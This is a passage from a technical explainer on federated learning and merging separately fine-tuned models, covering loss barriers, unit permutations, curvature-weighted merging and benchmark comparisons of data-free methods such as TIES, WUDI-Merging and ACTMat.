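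Finding a coordinator can be just as hard. Google coordinates the keyboard system, and Apheris coordinated the five drug companies. Faegre Drinker's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026) describes another pharmaceutical federation, which hired a law firm as an independent broker. The parties need to trust the coordinator with the security of their computers as well as with their updates. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite an August 2026 security warning about client software that many medical platforms can use. An attacker who took over the central server could run code on the hospitals' own computers. Some systems have no central server and the parties take turns as coordinator, but every party still needs compatible software and has to be online.

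Hospitals can sometimes train a model together over repeated rounds even when their networks can't connect directly. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a children's radiotherapy project in which firewalls blocked a direct connection between the Heidelberg and Utrecht sites. In every round, Heidelberg uploaded its model weights to a cloud storage service, software in Utrecht fetched them, and the new averaged weights went back the same way.

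Repeated training rounds are impossible when a party can no longer train. A hospital may have deleted its records at the end of a study, or a company may have closed and left only its model. People who merge fine-tuned models from public repositories usually can't run repeated rounds either, because they have no agreement with whoever trained the models.

Slow approvals can have the same effect. Suppose hospital C keeps its records in a secure environment and a committee needs two weeks to check each file that leaves it. A hundred rounds would take nearly four years. Eight rounds, as in the supercomputer project, would take 16 weeks, which might be acceptable if the committee agreed to meet that often. If the committee will approve only one release, C can send only its finished weights, which the combiner may not be able to use.

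Some owners will also agree to release a model once but not to an ongoing relationship. A manufacturer might license a finished model to a rival but refuse to install the rival's software next to its own confidential data. On phones, the limit is more likely to be traffic, since a phone may be able to upload 40 MB once but not in each of 100 rounds. The models must still be compatible even if each is sent only once. If A's network has 30 layers and B's has 40, the combiner cannot average their weights.

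McMahan and colleagues describe an extreme case of their method in which each party finishes training before the models are averaged once. They cite earlier mathematical work on simple models whose loss has no misleading low points, trained by parties with similar data. Even under these favourable conditions, the averaged model may be no better in the worst case than one a single party trained alone.

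## Theory: when separately trained weights can be combined

If each hospital can release its model only once, whoever combines the models has to work with finished ones. Neural networks are not linear, so the average of two good sets of weights may not be a good network. McMahan and colleagues warned that averaging "could produce an arbitrarily bad model". In a small experiment, they trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 examples. The average did worse than either network when the two started from different random weights, but it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either when they started from the same random weights.

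Researchers often explain this by picturing the loss as a landscape. Every possible set of weights is a point on a map, and the loss is the height of the ground at that point. Training moves downhill into a valley, or basin. The average of two networks lies halfway along the straight line between them. If both networks are in the same basin, the ground along that line stays low. If there is a ridge between them, the average may end up on top of it. The height of the ridge is called the loss barrier:

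$$B = \max_{0 \le \lambda \le 1} \big[\, L(\lambda w_A + (1-\lambda) w_B) - \lambda L(w_A) - (1-\lambda) L(w_B) \,\big].$$

When $B$ is close to zero, any mixture of the two networks does about as well as the networks themselves.

### The same function in a different order

Ridges arise partly because the units inside a network have no fixed order. For example, a network might have one input, $x$, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies $x$ by its own weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it is not, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights 1 and −1, the first unit responds to positive inputs and the second to negative ones, so the network outputs the absolute value of $x$ (3 for both 3 and −3). A second network with the units swapped has weights −1 and 1 and computes the same function. But averaging the two networks' weights gives 0 and 0, so the averaged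 network outputs zero for every input.

The units in any layer can be reordered without changing the network's outputs. Let $W_1$ be the weights leading into a layer, $W_2$ the weights leading out of it, and $P$ a matrix that reorders its units. Replacing $W_1$ with $PW_1$ reorders the units, and replacing $W_2$ with $W_2P^\top$ undoes the effect, because $P^\top P$ is the identity. Crisostomi points out that a layer of $d$ units has $d!$ possible orders and that the numbers for different layers multiply. For a single layer of 512 units, $d!$ has 1,167 digits. Two networks that start from different random weights are therefore very unlikely to settle on the same order.

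### What a shared starting model does

Fine-tuning largely avoids this problem, because pretraining has already given each unit its role before the hospitals begin training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) compared image models trained from the same pretrained weights with models trained from random ones. The pretrained models stayed in the same basin, while the others ended up in different basins. The pretrained models were also closer together and made more similar mistakes.

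Starting from the same random weights is often not enough. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) copied a network at some point in its training, finished training the two copies on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error along the line between their weights. When they made the copies before any training, the error on that line rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest. When they trained the network for a while before copying it, the rise almost disappeared. This took 3 per cent of the training for ResNet-20, a small image network, and 20 per cent for the larger ResNet-50. The digit networks of McMahan and colleagues were also small, which probably explains why a shared random start was enough for them. The hospitals are in a better position because their starting model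 is already fully pretrained.

Even a pretrained start does not guarantee a common basin. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied many copies of BERT, a public language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies were trained on the same data and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. They still fell into separate groups with barriers between them. Models in one group used grammar, while those in another relied on shared words and so might accept that "the dog scared the cat" implies "the dog was scared by the cat". Further training only made models well inside a group more firmly part of it. Something similar could happen if hospital A's model learned to recognise tumours by their shape and hospital C's by a quirk of its scanner, although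 these experiments covered only text.

### Matching the units

If the parties began from different random weights, the combiner can try reordering one network's units before averaging. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) introduced three algorithms for this. One runs the same inputs through both networks and pairs the units that respond alike, so it needs data. Another uses only the weights and looks for the order that makes the two networks' weights match most closely. Finding the best order for all layers at once would take far too long, so this algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly, reordering one at a time.

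Matching the networks of three hospitals in pairs can also give contradictory results. If the combiner matches A's units to B's, B's to C's and C's back to A's, a unit in A may end up matched to a different unit in A. Crisostomi's method avoids this by mapping every network's units to one common order.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, tested how much matching helps when two networks have the same training data but different random starts. Their own method arranges the units so that each network's signals have little effect on the other's weights, rather than trying to line up similar units. The merged network then runs both computations side by side, much like an ensemble. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100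 categories.

| Network and images | Original networks | Plain average | Weight matching | New method, weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 97.6 | 93.4 | 97.6 | 96.7 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.1 |
| ResNet-20, 16 times wider, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 89.5 |
| ResNet-20, 32 times wider, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 70.2 |

Hospitals train on different patients, which makes matching harder. When Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai trained the two networks on different categories of image or on different image collections, weight matching did worse than averaging without matching. Their new method came close to the accuracy of an ensemble. But in the CIFAR-10 version of this test, the merged network had only five outputs for ten categories, so each output stood for two unrelated categories, which would not work in a diagnostic model.

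Wider networks are also easier to combine. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without any matching and lost only about 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. But their networks were 16 or 32 times wider than usual, and making every layer 16 times wider multiplies the number of weights in most layers by about 256. They also used fairly simple image datasets. For narrow networks, *Git Re-Basin* reports that a path without a barrier "remains elusive" even after matching.

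*The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) describes a further problem, variance collapse. Matched units do not respond identically, so their average varies less from one input to the next than either unit did. If two units each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, their average has a variance of 0.75, and this reduction can compound from layer to layer. Rescaling the units helps a great deal, according to Crisostomi, but whoever combines the models needs some inputs to measure how the units respond. Agreeing on one public starting model is much easier for the hospitals than repairing a mismatch afterwards.

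### How the merge gap grows

Suppose the hospitals' models do end up in one basin. Each party's merge gap then follows from a standard approximation. Let $w_i$ be party $i$'s weights, $w_m$ the merged weights and $d_i = w_m - w_i$ the displacement between them. Near $w_i$, the party's loss is

$$L_i(w_m) = L_i(w_i) + g_i^\top d_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_i^\top H_i\, d_i + R_i.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient at $w_i$. $H_i$, called the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and $R_i$ collects the smaller remaining terms. Training normally stops near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero, so the second term almost vanishes. Subtracting $L_i(w_i)$, the loss of the party's own model, from both sides and ignoring $R_i$ gives

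$$\text{merge gap}_i \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_i^\top H_i\, d_i \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}(H_i)\,\lVert d_i \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(H_i)$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. Doubling the distance between a hospital's weights and the merged weights therefore quadruples its merge gap. Curvature matters just as much. A hospital whose loss is nearly flat can tolerate a large displacement, and a change that makes no difference to its predictions costs it nothing.

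Liu and colleagues derive a strict upper limit on the merge gap, with one term for training that stopped short of the minimum and another that grows with the cube of the distance. Drifting away from the shared starting model is risky because it can increase that distance. With plain averaging, $d_i$ is the average task vector minus party $i$'s own, so its length cannot exceed the party's own drift plus the average drift of all the parties. This is a worst case, because two hospitals whose weights moved far in the same direction would still be close to each other. In general, though, a hospital that fine-tunes for longer may improve its own model while making it harder to merge.

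### One weight and two parties

An example with a single weight, $w$, shows what the combiner loses when it receives only weights. Party 1 has the loss $9w^2$, so its best weight is 0. Party 2 has the loss $(w-1)^2$, so its best weight is 1. Pooled training would minimise the total,

$$9w^2 + (w-1)^2 = 10w^2 - 2w + 1.$$

The slope of this total is $20w - 2$, which is zero at $w = 0.1$.

| Choice of $w$ | Party 1's loss | Party 2's loss | Total |
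|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (party 1's model) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 (party 2's model) | 9.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 (plain average) | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 0.1 (pooled training) | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The plain average has almost three times the total loss of pooled training, and it is also worse than giving party 1's model to both parties. This is consistent with a theorem in *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026), which applies when the loss is quadratic and the models share a flat basin. Under those conditions, the merged model's loss is never higher than the weighted average of the individual models' losses. In the example, that average is 5.00 and the merged model's loss is 2.50. The theorem does not guarantee that the merged model will beat the better of the two individual models, which is what anyone combining them would want.

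Both merge gaps match the formula. The second derivatives are 18 for party 1 and 2 for party 2, and each party's weight is 0.5 away from the average. Half of 18 times 0.25 is 2.25, and half of 2 times 0.25 is 0.25. Party 1 suffers nine times as much from the same displacement, so its weight should count nine times as much:

$$w = \frac{18 \times 0 + 2 \times 1}{18 + 2} = 0.1.$$

Weighting by curvature gives exactly the pooled answer.

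A combiner that receives only weights gets the numbers 0 and 1 but not the curvatures. If party 1's loss were $w^2$ and party 2's were $9(w-1)^2$, the combiner would receive the same two numbers, but the pooled answer would be 0.9, and choosing 0.1 would give a total loss of 7.30. No rule that uses only those two numbers can find the right answer in both cases. The plain average, 0.5, is a cautious choice because it gives a total loss of 2.50 in either case.

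The missing curvature depends on the parties' records. Suppose each party has one record, with input $x$ and correct answer $y$, and its model predicts $xw$. If party 1's record has $x = 3$ and $y = 0$, its squared error is $9w^2$. If party 2's has $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, its squared error is $(w-1)^2$. The second derivative of the squared error with respect to $w$ is $2x^2$, which cannot be calculated from the final weight alone.

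Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, give the same rule for models with many weights. If $\Delta_i$ is party $i$'s task vector and $\lambda_i$ is the importance given to that party, the merged task vector is

$$\Delta_m = \Big(\sum_i \lambda_i H_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i \lambda_i H_i \Delta_i.$$

They also show that plain averaging works as well as averaging that accounts for curvature if all the parties have the same curvature, if their task vectors are identical, or if the differences in curvature are unrelated to the differences between task vectors.

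For a model with seven billion weights, a full Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries. A common shortcut is to estimate one curvature value for each weight and ignore how the weights affect one another. Lu and colleagues tested this shortcut with ViT-B/32 models on eight image-classification tasks, estimating the curvature from each task's training data. The separate fine-tuned models averaged 90.9 per cent accuracy. Plain averaging of their weights reached 65.3 per cent and the shortcut reached 53.9 per cent, so combining models with a crude curvature estimate can give lower accuracy than ignoring curvature.

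### From one weight to a layer

The curvature is much easier to handle one layer at a time. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. Let $X_i$ be a table of party $i$'s inputs to that layer, with one row for each record, and let $W_i$ be the party's trained weights. The party's own layer produces $X_i W_i$. A good merged layer $W$ should produce nearly the same outputs for every party, so the combiner minimises

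$$\sum_i \lVert X_i W - X_i W_i \rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_i X_i^\top X_i (W - W_i) = 0,$$

and solving for $W$ gives

$$W = \Big(\sum_i X_i^\top X_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i X_i^\top X_i\, W_i.$$

The inverse exists only if the parties' inputs together cover every direction. If they do not, the pseudoinverse, a standard substitute, takes its place. The one-weight example is a special case where $X_i^\top X_i$ is 9 for party 1 and 1 for party 2.

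The combiner already has the weights $W_i$, so $X_i^\top X_i$ is the only term in the formula that needs data. It is the second-moment matrix described earlier, except that it sums over the records instead of averaging them. Summing gives hospital A, with 60,000 patients, more influence than C, with 10,000, whereas averaging would give each hospital the same overall influence. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the matrix has about 16.8 million entries, regardless of the number of patients. A party can compute the matrix and send it along with the weights. Xu and colleagues instead estimate it from the change in the weights, as do Abdel Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026) in *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*.

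Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output, and starting weights of zero. Hospital A's patients vary only in the first input, and A learns the weights (3, 0). Hospital C's patients vary only in the second, and C learns (0, 5). The formula takes the first weight from A and the second from C, which gives (3, 5) and reproduces both hospitals' outputs exactly. Plain averaging gives (1.5, 2.5) and halves every output.

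For a model with a single linear layer, the formula can match pooled training. If each hospital's weights are the best least-squares fit to its correct answers $Y_i$, then $X_i^\top X_i W_i = X_i^\top Y_i$. Substituting this into the formula gives the least-squares solution for the pooled records, without the combiner receiving any of them.

The formula is no longer exact for deep networks. Each hospital computes $X_i$ with its own model, but in the merged network the second layer's inputs come from a merged first layer, so they differ slightly from $X_i$. The formula also ignores the nonlinear steps between layers. Abdel Hameed and colleagues extend an earlier result showing that the errors of the individual layers still limit how much the final loss can change. But their limit multiplies each layer's error by the most that all later layers could amplify it. If 30 later layers could each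 amplify an error by a factor of 1.2, the multiplier would be about 237, so the guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

### Where the theory stops

The merge-gap formula describes the loss well only near each party's own weights. Suppose two parties have the same loss, $(w^2-1)^2$, and one finds the solution $w = 1$ while the other finds $w = -1$. Both solutions have zero loss. Their average, $w = 0$, is at the peak between them, where the loss is 1, but the second-order formula predicts 4. Weighting by curvature does not help, because the curvature is 8 at both solutions and the weighted average is still 0. Lu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that all the fine-tuned models lie in a single basin. This assumption is plausible for hospitals that start from the same public model and whose weights stay close to it, but the experiments with BERT show that it can be false.

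Researchers understand some kinds of merging better than others. *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (2026) distinguishes averaging successive versions of one model, merging models trained on the same data, and merging models trained on different data. The hospitals need the third kind. For that kind, the paper reports that no existing theory both covered different merging methods and related the parties' training settings to the merged model's final error, and it proposes one.

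The theory also gives no guarantee when the parties' data conflict. In the one-weight example, even pooled training leaves a total loss of 0.90, because no single weight suits both parties. In a larger network, pooling can sometimes resolve a conflict. If hospitals A and C label similar scans differently because their patients differ in age, a model trained on all the records could learn to take age into account. If neither hospital's model has learned this, the layer formula can only find a compromise between the two models.

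A combiner with only the weights may not be able to detect a conflict, because the same weights can arise with or without one. In the two-input example, (3, 5) was perfect because each hospital's patients varied in a different input. If patients at both hospitals varied equally and independently in both inputs, the same weights, (3, 0) and (0, 5), would mean that each input's effect differed between the hospitals. The best compromise would then be (1.5, 2.5), which fits neither hospital well.

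## Experiments with methods that use the weights alone

A combiner that receives only finished weights lacks the curvature or input statistics it would need to join them well. It can use a simple rule that doesn't need these statistics, or try to estimate them from the weights. In tests on public datasets, the simple rules usually lose a lot of accuracy, while the best newer methods often come within three percentage points of pooled training, which these papers call joint or multi-task training.

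### Four simple rules

All four rules start from the task vectors. Suppose fine-tuning changed one weight by +0.6 at party 1, +0.2 at party 2 and −0.5 at party 3.

Plain averaging adds the mean change to the starting weight. Here the mean is 0.1.

Task arithmetic adds up the changes and multiplies the total by a number, λ, that the combiner chooses:

$$w = w_0 + \lambda \sum_i \Delta_i.$$

The changes add up to 0.3, so the weight moves by 0.3 if λ is 1 and by 0.12 if λ is 0.4. With three parties, a λ of one third is the same as plain averaging. A larger λ preserves more of what each party learned if the parties changed different weights, but it overshoots if they all learned the same thing. If all three changes had been +0.2, a λ of 1 would have moved the weight by 0.6, three times as far as any party's own training did.

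TIES tries to stop opposite changes from cancelling out. It has three steps.

1. In each task vector, keep only the largest changes, for example the top 10 per cent, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the positive changes and the negative changes separately, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average the changes that have the chosen sign, multiply by λ and add the result to the starting weight.

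Without trimming, and with a λ of 1, the positive changes in the example add up to 0.8 and the negative one has a size of 0.5. The method therefore keeps the positive changes, 0.6 and 0.2, and averages them to get 0.4. Some versions divide by the total number of parties instead, which gives 0.27. A change of 0.4 suits parties 1 and 2 but leaves the weight 0.9 away from party 3's own value, compared with 0.6 under plain averaging. Because the merge gap grows with the square of the distance, party 3's loss from this weight would be about 2.25 times as large as under plain averaging.

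Before another rule combines the changes, DARE drops each one at random with probability $p$ and divides the remaining ones by $1-p$, so that the expected change stays the same. If $p$ is 0.5 and DARE drops only party 2's change, the three changes become +1.2, 0 and −1.0. The result for any single weight is noisy, but a layer adds up the effects of many weights, so much of the noise cancels out. Dropping changes helps because the parties' changes then collide less often. If $p$ is 0.9, two parties both keep their changes to the same weight only 1% of the time.

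### Why changes in the weights reveal the inputs

The newer methods try to estimate the term missing from the layer-wise formula, which is the second-moment matrix of each party's inputs. They can do this because a layer's weights change in proportion to the inputs that pass through it. If an input is zero for one record, training on that record does not change the weights attached to that input. Large changes in the weights therefore suggest that the inputs were often large.

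To see this in symbols, let $x$ be one record's inputs to a layer, written as a row. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs, and let $\eta$ be the size of each training step. In the simplest kind of training, a party's total change is

$$\Delta_i = -\eta \sum x^\top g,$$

where the sum covers all records and all steps. Multiplying this by its own transpose gives

$$\Delta_i \Delta_i^\top = \eta^2 \sum \sum (g \cdot g')\, x^\top x',$$

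which pairs every term in the first sum with every other. When a term is paired with itself, the result is $x^\top x$ multiplied by the squared length of $g$. Those products add up to something close to the second-moment matrix.

The match is exact, apart from an overall scale, if three conditions hold: the products of different terms cancel out, the size of the gradient is unrelated to the inputs, and the layer's inputs stay about the same throughout fine-tuning. Abdel Hameed and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a public image model, on eight tasks and measured the error from violating each condition. All three errors were fairly small, and the error from changing inputs was the smallest.

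### WUDI-Merging

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It*, use the same connection in a method called WUDI-Merging. They define interference as the difference between the merged change and a party's own change. This difference harms a party only if it affects the kinds of input the party has. Since the task vector is roughly a weighted sum of those inputs, the combiner can use it as a substitute for them. For each layer, it looks for the merged change $\Delta_m$ that minimises

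$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2}\, \big\lVert \Delta_i^\top (\Delta_m - \Delta_i) \big\rVert^2.$$

Dividing by the squared size of each task vector keeps a party with large changes from dominating. The procedure is short.

1. Begin with the sum of all the task vectors.
2. For each linear layer in turn, take 300 gradient-descent steps that reduce the expression above.
3. Add the result to the starting model.

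Although this resembles training, it uses only the task vectors as input. The process took less than two minutes for ViT-B/32, which is about the same size as ViT-B/16 but divides each image into larger patches. Cheng and colleagues also derived a direct solution that needs no gradient descent, but it was usually less accurate and depended on an extra setting.

### Estimating the matrix directly

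Abdel Hameed and colleagues put the estimate straight into the layer-wise formula. They call the method ACTMat and presented it at the ICML 2026 conference as *Merging Adapted Models via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*. For each layer, the combiner multiplies each party's change by its own transpose and computes

$$W = \Big(\sum_i \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top\Big)^{+} \sum_i \Delta_i \Delta_i^\top\, W_i,$$

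where the plus sign stands for the pseudoinverse. It averages any weights that do not form a matrix. The method has no settings to tune.

In the earlier example of a layer with two inputs, hospital A's weights moved from zero to (3, 0) and hospital C's moved to (0, 5). The estimated matrix has diagonal entries 9 and 0 for A, and 0 and 25 for C. The formula then gives (3, 5), which is the right answer if each hospital's patients vary in a different input.

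The formula gives (3, 5) even if patients at both hospitals vary equally in both inputs. In that case, the best compromise is (1.5, 2.5), and (3, 5) has twice its total squared error. The formula treats a weight that did not move as evidence that its input did not vary, but A may have had plenty of data showing that the starting value was already correct. Real layers have hundreds of outputs, and each provides some evidence about the inputs, so the estimate is usually better than in this small example.

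The unknown scale can also cause problems. Because the estimate squares the changes, a hospital whose weights moved twice as far counts four times as much, however many patients it has. Abdel Hameed and colleagues found that the scales were similar across tasks in many layers, but they had fine-tuned their image models with the same settings. Three hospitals might train for different lengths of time, which could make their scales differ more.

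### ACE-Merging

ACE-Merging, by Xu and colleagues, is designed for parties whose changes differ greatly in size. It treats each layer as follows.

1. Subtract the average change across the layer's outputs from each task vector, then estimate the party's input matrix from what is left.
2. Compute a score for how unequal the parties' changes are. If it is above 0.3, rescale the matrices so that each party's has the same total along its diagonal.
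3. Add a small number, ε, to the diagonals to keep the calculation stable, and add a term that favours patterns the parties share.
4. Solve the layer-wise formula with these matrices.
5. If the score was above 0.3, strengthen the weaker of the main directions in the result so that a few directions do not dominate.

Xu and colleagues tested these additions on GPT-2, an older public language model. The basic formula scored 68.7 on average across seven language tasks. Rescaling raised that to 71.5, and the full method reached 74.1.

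### Results against separate and joint training

The most useful comparison comes from Abdel Hameed and colleagues, who report results for both the separate models and joint training. They fine-tuned the public language model T5-Large on seven multiple-choice tasks and the image models on eight collections, including cars, textures, satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. None of the merging methods used data.

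| | T5-Large | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 51.3 | 48.2 | 55.5 |
| Separate models | 82.4 | 90.4 | 94.6 |
| Joint training | 82.7 | 89.8 | 92.1 |
| Plain averaging | 50.9 | 65.5 | 72.2 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.4 | 59.8 | 26.5 | 24.3 |
| TIES | 71.7 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| DARE, then TIES | 73.7 | 67.7 | 75.6 |
| WUDI-Merging | 77.3 | 83.9 | 89.4 |
| ACTMat | 79.8 | 82.9 | 89.5 |

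With plain averaging, T5-Large performed slightly worse than the public model that everyone had started from. ACTMat scored 2.9 points below joint training on T5-Large, 2.6 points below on ViT-B/16 and 6.9 points below on ViT-B/32. The gap was smaller on ViT-L/14, a larger image model, where ACTMat reached 92.2 per cent and joint training 93.7.

Cheng and colleagues' own results for WUDI-Merging are similar. On ViT-B/32 the separate models averaged 90.8 per cent, joint training 88.9 and WUDI-Merging 85.2. WUDI-Merging scored only 0.2 points below the separate model on handwritten digits, but almost 10 points below it on textures, where the separate model scored 79.4 per cent, joint training 77.9 and WUDI-Merging 69.7. If the parties were hospitals, one hospital could bear most of the loss even when the average was good.

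A separate test in a master's project, *Evaluating Graph-Regularized Methods In Data-Free Model Merging* (Paikrao, 2026), supports WUDI-Merging. Paikrao merged five versions of the language model RoBERTa-Base. WUDI-Merging kept about 88.7 per cent of the separate models' scores on average, whereas plain averaging kept about 37 per cent.

ACE-Merging did even better on RoBERTa-Base, reaching 90.4 per cent of the separate models' scores over eight tasks, against 85.3 per cent for WUDI-Merging. On GPT-2 it scored 74.1, against 82.0 for the separate models, 70.0 for both task arithmetic and TIES, and 56.1 for plain averaging. Xu and colleagues don't compare these results with joint training. On ViT-B/16 they report 90.6 per cent for the usual eight image tasks, 1.5 points below the joint training result in the table, although the fine-tuned models were different.

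Accuracy falls as the number of merged models grows. With 20 versions of ViT-B/16, the separate models averaged about 93 per cent, ACE-Merging 82.1 and ACTMat 80.7. WUDI-Merging dropped to 66.0, about the same as plain averaging. Cheng and colleagues had described WUDI-Merging as robust to additional tasks, but had tested it on no more than eight.

Comparisons with methods that do use data also need care. Cheng and colleagues list RegMean, which applies the layer-wise formula with real input statistics, at 71.8 per cent on ViT-B/32, but Abdel Hameed and colleagues got 83.0 per cent with it. They found that a common way of collecting the statistics misses part of each attention layer, and that correcting this gained 3.6 points. Some weights-only methods may therefore have appeared to beat RegMean because researchers compared them with a faulty version.

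### Large language models

Results on large language models are more mixed. Cheng and colleagues merged three models with 13 billion weights each, one fine-tuned for following instructions, one for mathematics and one for programming. WUDI-Merging scored slightly higher than the specialist models on instructions and mathematics, but on one programming test it kept only 58.3 per cent of the specialist's score. DARE followed by TIES kept 80 per cent on that test but did much worse on mathematics. Cheng and colleagues think the mathematics and programming models conflict.

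Abdel Hameed and colleagues got better results merging three versions of OLMo-3-7B, a public model with seven billion weights. Its developers had trained the versions by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from automatic checks of its answers. The three versions specialised in mathematics, programming and instruction following, and averaged 54.1 per cent on tests of their own specialties. On the same tests, the merged model averaged 54.2 per cent with ACTMat, 53.7 with WUDI-Merging and 49.4 with plain averaging. Neither experiment compared merging with joint training.

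*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) is the broadest evaluation. The researchers took four public models with three to eight billion weights and 12 fine-tuned versions of each that other people had published. Some overlapped in purpose or conflicted. For most group sizes, the researchers drew 15 random groups, merged each by six methods and tested the results on 16 standard benchmarks. The table shows the average change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points.

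| Method | 2 models merged | 4 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| TSV-M | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

TSV-M and Iso-C break each layer's changes into main directions and adjust these before recombining them. They are among the better methods on image tasks, scoring over 88 per cent on ViT-B/16 in Abdel Hameed and colleagues' tests, but here they made the language models worse. Hitit and colleagues found that both methods moved the weights much further from the starting model than task arithmetic did, probably out of the starting model's basin. TIES could not improve or worsen the models much, because the researchers set its λ to only 0.1.

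Even task arithmetic gained only about one point on average from merging 12 models, and for one of the four starting models the result was still worse than the best fine-tuned version. But only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions had beaten their own starting model, so there was little improvement to combine. The study measures general ability, not whether a merged model keeps the skill each version was trained for. It also leaves out joint training, WUDI-Merging, ACTMat and ACE-Merging.

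TSV-M was the best method on the three OLMo versions, at 55.1 per cent, so it does not always do badly on large language models. The OLMo versions had clearly separate roles, unlike Hitit and colleagues' random groups. Models that hospitals train for the same diagnosis would also overlap heavily, although with fewer conflicting purposes.

### Add-on weights on phones

Merging models can also save storage on phones. A language model small enough for a phone, with perhaps one to five billion weights, is often poor at tasks it was not trained for. According to *HydraOpt* (2025), developers therefore commonly give it a separate add-on, called an adapter, for each task, such as summarising or translating. At 40 megabytes each, the size of the add-on in the earlier example, 20 adapters would need 800 megabytes. Merging them into four would reduce that to 160 megabytes.

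The most common type of adapter, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, stores the change to a layer as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a typical adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million. But merging adapters by averaging their thin matrices separately can give the wrong change. If each matrix were a single number, one adapter could have 1 and 1 and another −1 and −1, and both would change the layer by 1. Averaging the numbers separately gives 0 and 0, so the change disappears. Averaging the products gives the correct change of 1, but for real matrices the result generally has a higher rank and needs more storage.

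Merging usually loses some accuracy, even when storage is ignored. Abdel Hameed and colleagues merged rank-16 adapters for T5-Large and got 76.7 per cent with ACTMat, compared with 79.2 for the separate adapters and 57.2 for plain averaging. On ViT-B/16, ACTMat reached 78.6 per cent and the separate adapters 84.1. The researchers give no joint-training result for adapters.

*Data-driven Clustering and Merging of Adapters for On-device Large Language Models* (2026) proposes sorting adapters into groups and merging only within each group, which may be better than merging them all into one. The method uses data, which is less of a problem for a phone maker that trained all the adapters itself. Results from merging adapters to save space are therefore little evidence of how well merging would work for adapters trained on private messages on different people's phones.

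### Choosing λ without data

Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE all need a value for λ, and tuning it can require data, although many papers call these methods data-free. On ViT-B/16, task arithmetic scored 24.3 per cent with a preset λ of 0.4 and 76.1 per cent when Abdel Hameed and colleagues tuned λ on held-out examples.

Chaves, Valle and Avila (2025), in *Weight Weaving*, complain that researchers often tune λ on the same data they use to report accuracy. In the first papers, researchers tried a range of values on separate validation data, but in several later ones they used the test data. Someone combining models in practice has no such data. The reported accuracy is also likely to be too high, because the researchers chose λ to suit those examples.

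Their solution, Weight Weaving, merges the models at every λ in a range, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, instead of choosing a single value. It then averages these merged changes with the original task vectors. For the weight with changes of +0.6, +0.2 and −0.5, task arithmetic gives ten merged changes from 0.03 to 0.30. Averaging these ten with the three original changes gives 0.15, the same as task arithmetic with a λ of 0.5. With eight models, the same calculation is equivalent to a λ of about 0.36.

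So the combiner still chooses λ indirectly by choosing the range. For the eight image tasks, Chaves and colleagues used wider ranges for some methods. They followed the papers that introduced those methods, whose developers had data to experiment with. Weight Weaving improved all six merging methods they tested, by an average of 0.7 to 15.9 points across several kinds of experiment. Most of the gain came from models trained on one task after another and from tests on tasks that none of the merged models had learned. On the usual eight image tasks with ViT-B/16, it made five of the six methods slightly to moderately worse.

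Newer methods depend less on λ, but some have other settings that need tuning. Xu and colleagues set ε in ACE-Merging to 0.04 for GPT-2 and to 0.00001 for most other models, a 4,000-fold difference. Someone combining a new type of model would not know which value to use. Raising ACE-Merging's threshold for unequal changes from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered the GPT-2 score from 74.1 to 69.4, below that of task arithmetic. ACTMat avoids this problem because it has no settings to tune.

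If a few examples are available, tuning λ may be a poor use of them. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, set aside 10 per cent of the training data for nine image tasks. Fine-tuning the merged ViT-B/32 model on these examples raised its accuracy by 9 to 20 points, depending on the merging method. This always worked better than using the examples to tune λ, even with only one example per class. Fine-tuning the public starting model on all the set-aside examples, without any task vectors, also beat task arithmetic, TIES and DARE with a tuned λ.

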